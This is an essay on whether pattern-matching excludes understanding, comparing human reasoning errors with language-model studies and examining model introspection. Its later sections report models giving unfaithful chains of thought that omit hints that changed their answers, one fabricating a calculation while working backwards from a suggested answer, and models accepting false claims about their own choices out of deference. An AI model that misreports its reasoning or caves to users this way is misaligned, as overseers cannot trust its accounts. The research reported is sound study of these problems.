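Block's lookup-table machine would be impossible to build. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation needs a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly. His example is a good reason to reject that idea, but we can learn little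 from it about real machines, which could not store the table. He also considered a version of the parity argument, in which people turn out to work by lookup too. He was not sure what he would conclude about people in that case, but he thought the evidence from psychology was overwhelmingly against their working that way.

A machine with less memory can match a few features of a sentence. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program could reply to sentences nobody had anticipated only because it ignored most of the words in them.

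The expert in Chi's study, who saw that a falling block gives up its energy to a spring, also answered by matching the problem to similar earlier ones. But the similarity was a relation between quantities, and recognising that relation is a large part of understanding mechanics.

| What the method matches | Example | What should defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole questions | Block's machine | Any question missing from the list |
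| Surface features | Weizenbaum's program | A familiar surface with a different principle underneath |
| Relations between the parts | An expert who sees that energy is conserved | A kind of problem the expert has never learned to analyse |

"It is only pattern-matching" is therefore a serious objection to a system that matches whole questions or surface features, but it has no force against one that matches relations, because people who understand a subject match relations too.

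In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about the claim that models only predict the next token. An account of how a system produces its answers can replace an explanation in terms of understanding only if the two are incompatible. Lookup is incompatible with understanding, but next-token prediction is not obviously so, since continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a problem in logic. The description "predicts the next token" also fits a model's right and wrong answers equally well, so it gives no way to tell which problems the model will fail.

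A model's training also doesn't settle which kind of matching it uses. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* points out that developers now also reward models for completing tasks, which can lead the models to sequences of actions that their training text never contained. It concedes that models still lack much of the contact with the world that people have.

### Four cards

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that shows how much human reasoning depends on familiar content. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other?

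The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 cannot break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that 46% of people chose the equivalent of D and 3, 33% chose D alone, and only 4% were right. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual success rate below 10%. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved such puzzles less than half the time in a study cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022).

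Now suppose the cards stand for people in a bar and show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before. Nautilus reports that when Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people in 1982 to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers, 75% solved the puzzle.

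*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises sixteen of the explanations psychologists have offered. Wason thought that people look for cases that would confirm the rule. Jonathan Evans later suggested that they choose the cards the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching bias. The two ideas make different predictions if the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it does not have a 3 on the other". A 3 with a D behind it would now break the rule, so people looking for confirmation should avoid the 3. According to Abe and colleagues, people still tend to choose the cards the rule mentions, so they now get the right answer by a bad method, as Benny did when he multiplied decimals.

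Neither idea explains why the bar makes the puzzle easier. Memories of being asked for identification may help, but people also do better with rules such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", which few of them have had to enforce. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* explains that by the mid-1980s researchers were looking for a kind of knowledge more abstract than particular memories but less abstract than formal logic. One theory was that people have general rules for reasoning about permission and obligation. Another was that evolution equipped them to catch cheats. The two versions are also different tasks, since a police officer takes the law for granted and looks for people breaking it, whereas someone solving the original puzzle has to work out how to test whether the rule is true.

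*Optimal data selection* defends the most common choices as rational. Suppose you suspect that a certain mushroom makes people ill. The logical test is to ask healthy people whether they have eaten it. But if few people eat the mushroom and most are healthy, you could question hundreds of healthy people and learn almost nothing. You would learn more by asking sick people what they ate, which is like turning over the 3.

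Another theory is that people pick the matching cards by intuition and find possible counterexamples by deliberating. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, describes an analysis of 228 experiments that supported this theory.

Someone who solves the bar version of the task but fails the version with letters and numbers has a patchy grasp of conditional rules, by the standard that counted against Mazur's students. But mathematicians reason with such rules for a living, so if many of them also choose the wrong cards, that mistake is weak evidence that a person cannot reason.

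### Walking whales

People's knowledge of the world also affects how they judge syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. The argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but its absurd conclusion tempts people to reject it.

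The opposite temptation is to accept an argument like "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers". The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. An argument of the same form would prove that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice. Lampinen and colleagues report that in a 1983 experiment by Evans and others, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this belief bias.

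Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable works well outside logic exercises. If an argument concludes that whales can walk, something is wrong with it, and most people care more about whether a conclusion is true than about whether it follows from the premises. People who judge arguments this way in a logic exercise are using sound knowledge of whales to answer a question about logic.

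People can answer by resemblance even when they know an exact rule. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes research in which nearly all adults could define an even number but often misclassified numbers like 798, which looks odd because two of its three digits are odd.

### Patterns that experts recognise

Matching patterns can also be a skill. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. In middle-game positions the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

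The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess rather than from a better memory. Pieces he placed in quick succession tended to defend one another, stand close together or share a colour, so he seemed to remember groups of related pieces. The study had only three players, but later research with many more players confirmed the large advantage on real positions and found a small one on random boards.

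Gary Klein found something similar in the 1980s when he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about more than 150 decisions. In about four-fifths of them, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do without comparing options, though he sometimes imagined the plan first to see whether it would work. One lieutenant ordered his crew out of a burning house because something felt wrong. The fire had not responded to water as a kitchen fire should, and the room was too hot and too quiet. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

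The lieutenant credited his decision to extrasensory perception. He was wrong, but he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together, which is a practical kind of understanding. Klein's evidence comes from people's recollections, which can be inaccurate, and experts' intuitions can also be wrong. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about the subject, concluded that people should trust such intuitions only in fields that are regular enough to learn and that give plenty of practice with feedback.

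### The same problems for people and models

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new reasoning problems and gave them to both people and language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models both did well, and it hardly mattered whether the right answer was believable. With syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

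The four-card puzzle was harder, and people overall did no better than someone choosing two cards at random. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and most of them also did better with realistic rules. In the other two tasks, the models tended to struggle with the same problems as people. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models, and that a system whose answers depend on content may still be reasoning.

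Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100% correctly when logic agreed with belief and 99.2% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, scored 82% and 35%. But Llama accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, and because of the way the researchers classified their problems, a program that always answered "invalid" would score about 78% and 26%. The gap between Llama's scores is therefore little evidence of belief bias, and Gemini showed almost none.

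*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) used a more balanced set. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it correctly judged 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. When it wrote a chain of thought first, the figures were 95% and 92.5%. It had no training in logic between the two tests, so it had a capacity that it did not use when it answered immediately. But a chain of thought does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote logical-looking steps to justify a conclusion that was believable but did not follow from the premises, such as "No birds are cows".

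Some newer models still make mistakes on the four-card puzzle. Abe and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 80 rules about duties and 80 arbitrary rules. The best models got almost every duty problem right, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 100% to 70% on arbitrary rules and Qwen3-32B from 98.8% to 60%. The content of the rules clearly affected both models, though both did much better on arbitrary rules than people usually do.

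*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest, stronger commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported on well-known tests of human bias. These tests are widely discussed online, so the models may have learned the answers. *DERELAB* (2026) used a less familiar task, which tested whether models would withdraw a conclusion when new information undermined it. For example, someone who has assumed that a bird can fly should change their mind on learning that it is a penguin. In problems that relied on such assumptions, GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time.

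The organisers of a 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of language-technology contests, acknowledge that researchers still dispute how far models reason independently of content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a study of models' internal workings, which found that models learn content-independent mechanisms for reasoning but that knowledge of the world interferes with them. If so, these models match on both structure and content.

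### Making sense of nonsense

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas removed most of a passage's content by replacing nearly all its nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and small words such as "the", then asked a model to translate the passage into ordinary English. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything by itself, but within a paragraph of similar nonsense, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

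They tried the same thing with a sports report on the day it appeared, so the model could not have seen it in training. One phrase became "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed this as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which was almost exactly right. The numbers had been left unchanged, and they were a clue that the sport was American football. But the model named the wrong teams, and it turned seven years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth", which reversed the writer's point.

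Another test used an online question about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated this as a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers put back only the word "Netherlands", o3 translated it as a question about Dutch smoked beef and got nearly all the other details right.

To do this, the model had to use relations between the remaining words, along with what it had learned about football contracts and Dutch food. A table of stored sentences could not do it, nor could a program that looked for key words, because there were hardly any left. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern-matching is "not an alternative to 'real' intelligence, but rather a key ingredient". They compare the process to recognising a blurred word with the help of the words around it. They suggest that people arrive at mathematics and science by adding tools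 such as notation and diagrams to minds that work in this way.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas offer these translations as illustrations ahead of a fuller study, and some of the mistakes in them are serious. The examples are good evidence that matching can be structural, but weaker evidence that models do it the way people do. People seem to be much worse at the task, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say they don't yet know why.

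### Similar errors with different causes

People and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues accept that models may have acquired their content effects by copying people, since the text they learned from includes people's bad arguments. Alternatively, people and models may show these effects for the same reason. Most of the arguments that either encounters are about familiar things and reach believable conclusions, so knowledge of the world is usually a good guide.

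The details of the errors suggest that their causes differ at least in part. In the four-card puzzle, the models Lampinen and colleagues tested made fewer matching errors than people did, and more often chose cards like the F, which are irrelevant to the rule. Among the newer models, gpt-oss-20b behaved more like people. With rules about duties, it chose the card that could break the second half of the rule 92.5% of the time when the rule mentioned that card, and 47.5% when it did not. The larger gpt-oss-120b erred in the opposite direction on arbitrary rules. It wrongly chose the equivalent of the 3 only 5% of the time when the rule mentioned that card, but 25% when it did not.

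Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. As a model processes an argument, it produces long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the arguments that the model called valid, and subtracted the average for those it called invalid:

*v* = *μ*(valid) − *μ*(invalid)

The result is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to validity. A direction for truth, found in the same way, had an average similarity to it of between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the truth direction to the model's internal numbers could make it call an invalid argument valid. In these models, truth and validity were apparently mixed up. Psychologists usually explain belief bias in people as a quick intuition that slower reasoning fails to correct. People may also confuse truth with validity, but nobody can run the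 same experiment on them.

If the causes do differ, sharing our errors is no evidence that models reason as we do. But those errors do not rule out understanding either, since people who reason well also make them. A difference between a model's method and ours does not rule it out either. A better test, as with Mazur's students, is to change the surface of the problems. Poddar and colleagues did this by rewriting their syllogisms with nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and reversing the order of the premises. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on all four versions of an argument 99% of the time. A model that only repeated people's opinions about familiar things would have had no opinions to repeat about the nonsense words.

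## Whether language models know how they reached their answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues had to look inside their models to find out why the models mixed up truth and validity. They couldn't rely on asking the models, because a model's account of its own method can be false, as people's often are. In a simple example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as it added 36 and 59, and also asked it how it had got the answer.

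### Adding 36 and 59

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits. The model had in effect memorised, as people memorise their tables, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It then combined the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

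When asked how it had reached 95, the model said that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found a different one inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance.

The tracing method captures only a fraction of what a model computes and may distort some of that. The question was also ambiguous, because someone who asks how you got a sum often just wants to check it. A person who remembered that 6 and 9 make 15 and estimated the rest might also talk about carrying. But the model's answer was wrong as an account of what it had done.

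Children can also misreport how they reached an answer. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. A child can add and then subtract, or can notice that the last two numbers cancel and answer 18. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes how 31 German children who did not use this shortcut at first worked on such problems in weekly sessions and explained their method after each one. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds, too fast to have done the calculation, and showed no sign of calculating, but still claimed to have added and subtracted. The researchers counted this as using the shortcut unconsciously.

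Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they first reported it. Their times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before they first used it to less than 3 seconds on the problem where they did. Some may have said they calculated because they thought adults wanted to hear that. But about 80% reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it, so they had the words to describe it.

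In a computer simulation that Siegler and a colleague later made of the process, a child can describe a method only when the number of times they have used it, multiplied by the average time it takes, passes a threshold. A 12-second calculation scores 12 on its first use, while a 3-second shortcut needs four uses to reach the same score. This would explain why the children could describe the slow method from the start but not the quick one.

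*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a comparable delay in language models. During training, the models learned to make good decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them, an ability that then appeared quite suddenly. A finished model's weights do not change as people use it, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have caught up just by doing more sums, as the children did.

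### How to test a chain of thought

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. A chain of thought might seem more likely to be accurate because it comes before the answer and can change it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it leaves out some internal steps.

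Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side is 13, because 5² + 12² = 13², and that the perimeter is 30. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes several ways to test whether such steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers can change a step, for example by replacing 13 with 16, and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model was not relying on that step. They can try to erase the knowledge behind a step from the model's weights. They can also add a hint to the question, such as a false statement that the three sides add up to 32, and see whether a model that answers 32 mentions the hint.

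*CRoS* (2026), which presents a way to train models to write more faithful chains, explains how to score the hint test. Researchers start with questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. They add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then they calculate

faithfulness = (switches where the chain acknowledges the hint's influence) ÷ (all switches).

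If a model switches to the hinted answer on 80 questions and its chain of thought mentions the hint on 20 of them, it scores 25%. This design avoids the problem with Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs, where nobody could tell which students the cue had influenced. A model that was right without the hint and gives the hinted answer with it has almost certainly followed the hint, especially if the question is open-ended and the model is unlikely to give that answer by chance.

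In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the rate for the same experiment at well under 20%, perhaps because the rate varied by kind of hint. By either account, the models usually didn't mention a hint that had changed their answer. Rewarding them for correct answers during training made their chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

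Some chains of thought leave things out, and others also report work that the model appears not to have done. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. The model claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The problem multiplied the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and presented this as a step towards the answer. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched the computation the researchers found inside the model.

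In other cases a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it without comment. It may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so something the model did not write down must have produced the right one.

The hint test can exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues note. A chain that doesn't mention the hint may still describe real steps, as the stocking shoppers' reasons may have. Chains also seem to describe a model's reasoning more accurately when the model needs them to reach its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes research in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems required more computation, and in models with special training in reasoning. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything,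 so its answer can be right even if its account of the method is wrong. If it can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, at least some of those steps must contribute to the answer.

### Swapped choices for people and models

Experiments with hints test whether a model reports an influence on its answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested a more basic ability, whether people and models can tell what they chose. AI developers pay people to compare two AI responses and pick the better one, then train models on those preferences. Wu adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to this task.

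Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses. On ten of the trials, the next page showed one response by itself and asked why it was better. On four of those ten, it was the response they had rejected, under a heading that told them they had selected it. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus, then praised the other one, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

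Some of the reasons people gave fitted only the swapped response, as in this case, while others fitted the response they had originally chosen or were too vague to tell. The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went entirely unnoticed, because a swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that this was not the response they had picked. Nine people who never wrote this described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants may also have had only weak preferences, since their choices matched the preferences already recorded for those pairs 56.1% of the time, and chance would give about 50%.

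Wu then gave fifteen models 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked a response and gave its reasons. Wu next told the model, calmly but falsely, that it had preferred the other response, and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed one response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then accepted that it had preferred that response and praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant".

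In another version, the models' first answer was just a letter, with no reasons. In this version, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in three other models and fell in one, while six continued to object almost every time.

When a model objects to being told that it chose response A, it may only be rereading its earlier answer, which is part of the text it is processing. If that answer contains several sentences praising response B, a different model could also see that the first one did not choose A, and so could a person who had no idea how it made its choice.

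Self-knowledge in a stronger sense requires privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching your own behaviour. Morris's home-choosers seem to have had some privileged access to their decisions, since they did better than observers who had seen every choice. An observer with the transcript could have done everything Wu's models did. Some of the models may not even have needed their earlier answer, since both responses were still in the text for them to compare again.

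DeepSeek-R1's errors are harder to interpret than they look. It often went along with the false statement even though the letter it had chosen was still in the text. It may have been deferring to the user. Wu found that deference was common when he told models correctly which response they had chosen but said that the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across the thirteen models he tested properly on this.

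The results for people and models are therefore not comparable. People saw the wrong text and had nothing to check it against, since the page did not show the other response or say whether they had picked A or B. The models saw a false label, but they also saw both responses and their own earlier answer. To give both groups the same task, Wu would have had to either tell people they had chosen the other response while their original choice was still on the screen, which most would presumably have objected to, or alter the record the models saw.

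### A secret choice

A language model asked to recall a choice it never wrote down may have no choice to recall. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models named one, but their answers varied across the ten options from run to run.

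The models had not chosen anything. A model's internal state depends on its weights and the text so far, and both were identical in every run through the reply "DONE". If one run later produced a 3 and another a 7, the difference must have arisen when the software picked the token for the final answer. By contrast, two people who silently choose different cards are already thinking different things when they both say "done".

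Shkolnikov then put a choice into the text, for example by telling the model that its secret choice was number 8. The models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and in a separate test they correctly named the item at that position in all 160 cases. When he let a model pick an option openly and left the choice in the text, it kept to that choice about 99% of the time. The models also gave reasons for whichever option had come up, and repeated any reason the text had already supplied.

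This differs from most human confabulation. Maier's participants failed to report a real cause, the swinging cord, whereas Shkolnikov's models reported a choice that had never happened. Chater's claim that there is nothing settled to know describes this game better than it describes people, but it does not apply to everything models do. A definite process led Claude 3.5 Haiku to 95, so a correct report was possible. A model that writes a private chain of thought could also note its secret choice there, if the software keeps the note in the text.

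### Planting a thought

Conversation alone cannot show whether a model is reporting on its internal processes, because models are trained on many descriptions of thinking and can imitate them. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore planted known ideas inside Claude models at Anthropic in 2025 and checked whether the models detected them.

Lindsey found a direction for bread inside the model, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity, so that he could plant the idea. He recorded the model's internal numbers just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted their average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. On the injection trials, he added a multiple of the bread direction to its internal numbers while it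 processed the question and wrote its reply.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right idea about 20% of the time. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have worked out the idea by reading its own reply. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, which suggests they had not simply made it agreeable.

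Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the internal state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written output. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. A model does not meet this last condition if an injection merely pushes it to end the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models he tested ever meet it.

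The model failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it succeeded, it often described how the thought felt, and Lindsey could not check those descriptions, which the model may have made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the swapped photographs than Wu's, because it altered the record. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model typically replied that it was an accident. But if he had injected the idea of bread while the model processed the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented an explanation for it. Injecting the idea after the answer did not have this effect.

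The word "bread" appeared in the transcript in every case, so rereading it cannot explain the difference. The model must have drawn on its earlier internal state. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's result. After reading the sentence, the model already favoured some words over others, so it had something to compare the forced word with. Its invented explanations do resemble those of people who explained why they had picked a face they had actually rejected.

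### Whether this is introspection

Other researchers have since found that some freely downloadable models can detect injections too. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one setting, with no false alarms. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. A similar model acquired the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, but not when they trained it only to imitate good ones. Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. The researchers suspect that models learn during training to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of their ability.

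The ability is fragile, though. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection in models helped a Qwen model but cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's test, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that were odd for another reason, because the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the models could also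 answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

They could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter the models' internal numbers. They also accept that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from, so a model that confuses the two sources may still be able to introspect. But until a model can tell an injection from an odd prompt, its success in the original test is weak evidence that it is observing its own internal states.

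Some apparent self-knowledge needs no inside information. An example is a model's report of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model generally reports a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. A different model that reads the same text estimates the temperature just as accurately.

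The nearest equivalent to Morris's study of homes is an experiment, described by Lindsey, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices using random weights for different features. The models could then report accurately how much each feature counted, without seeing any of their choices. General ideas about what matters would not have helped, because the weights were random. But Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, in which case they were not observing their decisions as they made them. The same doubt arose about Morris's choosers.

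Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to predict the first. Song and colleagues replied that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and that a model is most like itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the evidence for privileged access in models as mixed.

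### What a false account shows about the subject

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, but the method it described is a correct way to add them and gives 95. The false account is therefore no reason to think that the model misunderstands addition, just as the professor's story about monkeys was no reason to think that he misunderstood pendulums.

The model's use of addition is better evidence. The part of the model that adds a 6 and a 9 also became active when it predicted the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it calculated a journal's year from its volume number. Neither text mentioned adding, so the model had to detect that the problem called for addition, which is the kind of step that Feynman's candidate missed with the glass book.

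Chains of thought need more care because they contain claims about the problem being solved as well as about the model. When Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 because that led to the suggested answer, it had no mathematical reason for choosing that value. This is evidence that it could not solve the problem, just as it would be if a pupil worked backwards from the answer in the back of the book.

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested how well language models explain a subject, rather than themselves. The models chose settings for compilers, programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. They often chose settings that worked but gave the wrong reason, so their success rate was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanation. When they adjusted the settings for training other AI systems, they were 30 points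 better at explaining what was happening than at improving it. A model that is wrong about why a compiler setting works is wrong about compilers, not just about itself, which counts against its understanding of compilers.

A mistake about one's own method is much weaker evidence of not understanding the problem. Siegler's children used the shortcut without reporting it on 9% of all trials, but in the group that practised it most, this rose to 80% on the three problems just before a child first reported it. They were most likely to misdescribe their method just as they were coming to see that adding and subtracting the same number makes no difference, so their false reports were a sign of progress. It would be a mistake to conclude from those reports that the children did not understand the problems, and the same mistake to conclude from Claude's false account of carrying the 1 that it does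 not understand addition.

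## Excusing failures in people and counting them against machines

A child who misreports a shortcut can still get credit for understanding subtraction, and we make similar allowances for adults. Linguists tend to blame tiredness or limited memory when a fluent English speaker accepts an ungrammatical sentence, but some of them conclude that a language model doesn't know the grammar when it accepts the same sentence. Defenders of machine understanding call this a double standard. If they are right, it violates step 4 of the parity argument, which requires similar verdicts on similar evidence. Some linguists reply that the uneven treatment now favours the machines.

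### Failing despite competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in the 1960s. Competence was a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance was what the speaker did with it on a given occasion, including any slips. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an extreme example of someone who has competence but fails to perform. If something blocks your view of a page, you can't read it, but you haven't lost the ability to read.

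Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that a test result can overstate or understate what someone knows. A student who cheats may pass without knowing the subject, and a student who knows it may fail because of nerves. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models almost always consider only the first, and seldom ask whether a model that scores badly may still have the ability being tested.

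In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) had made a similar complaint about research on image recognition. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under similar constraints, so that researchers can tell superficial differences from deep ones. People who study animals face the same difficulty, because an animal that sees a mark on its face in a mirror and leaves it there may not recognise itself, or may not care about the mark.

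### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also be unfair because it overrates the people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, which he defines as scoring nonhumans against "an inflated conception of human competence". He complains that critics of AI examine the machine's score closely but pay little attention to how the human score was chosen or marked.

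*Language models and psychological sciences* gives the example of an AI researcher who might assume that people never go wrong about whether a number is even, when about 20% of people believe that 400 is more even than 798. The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone building an assistant wants it to make no mistakes, while a psychologist who wants a model of the human mind would like it to make the mistakes people make. Neither standard is quite right for judging understanding, where the useful comparison is with people who understand the subject, such as the professors in Mason and Singh's study, who sorted physics problems far better than the beginners did.

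### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

Anthropocentric bias means judging a system by human standards without justification. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of it. One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of that ability, when something unrelated may have caused the failure.

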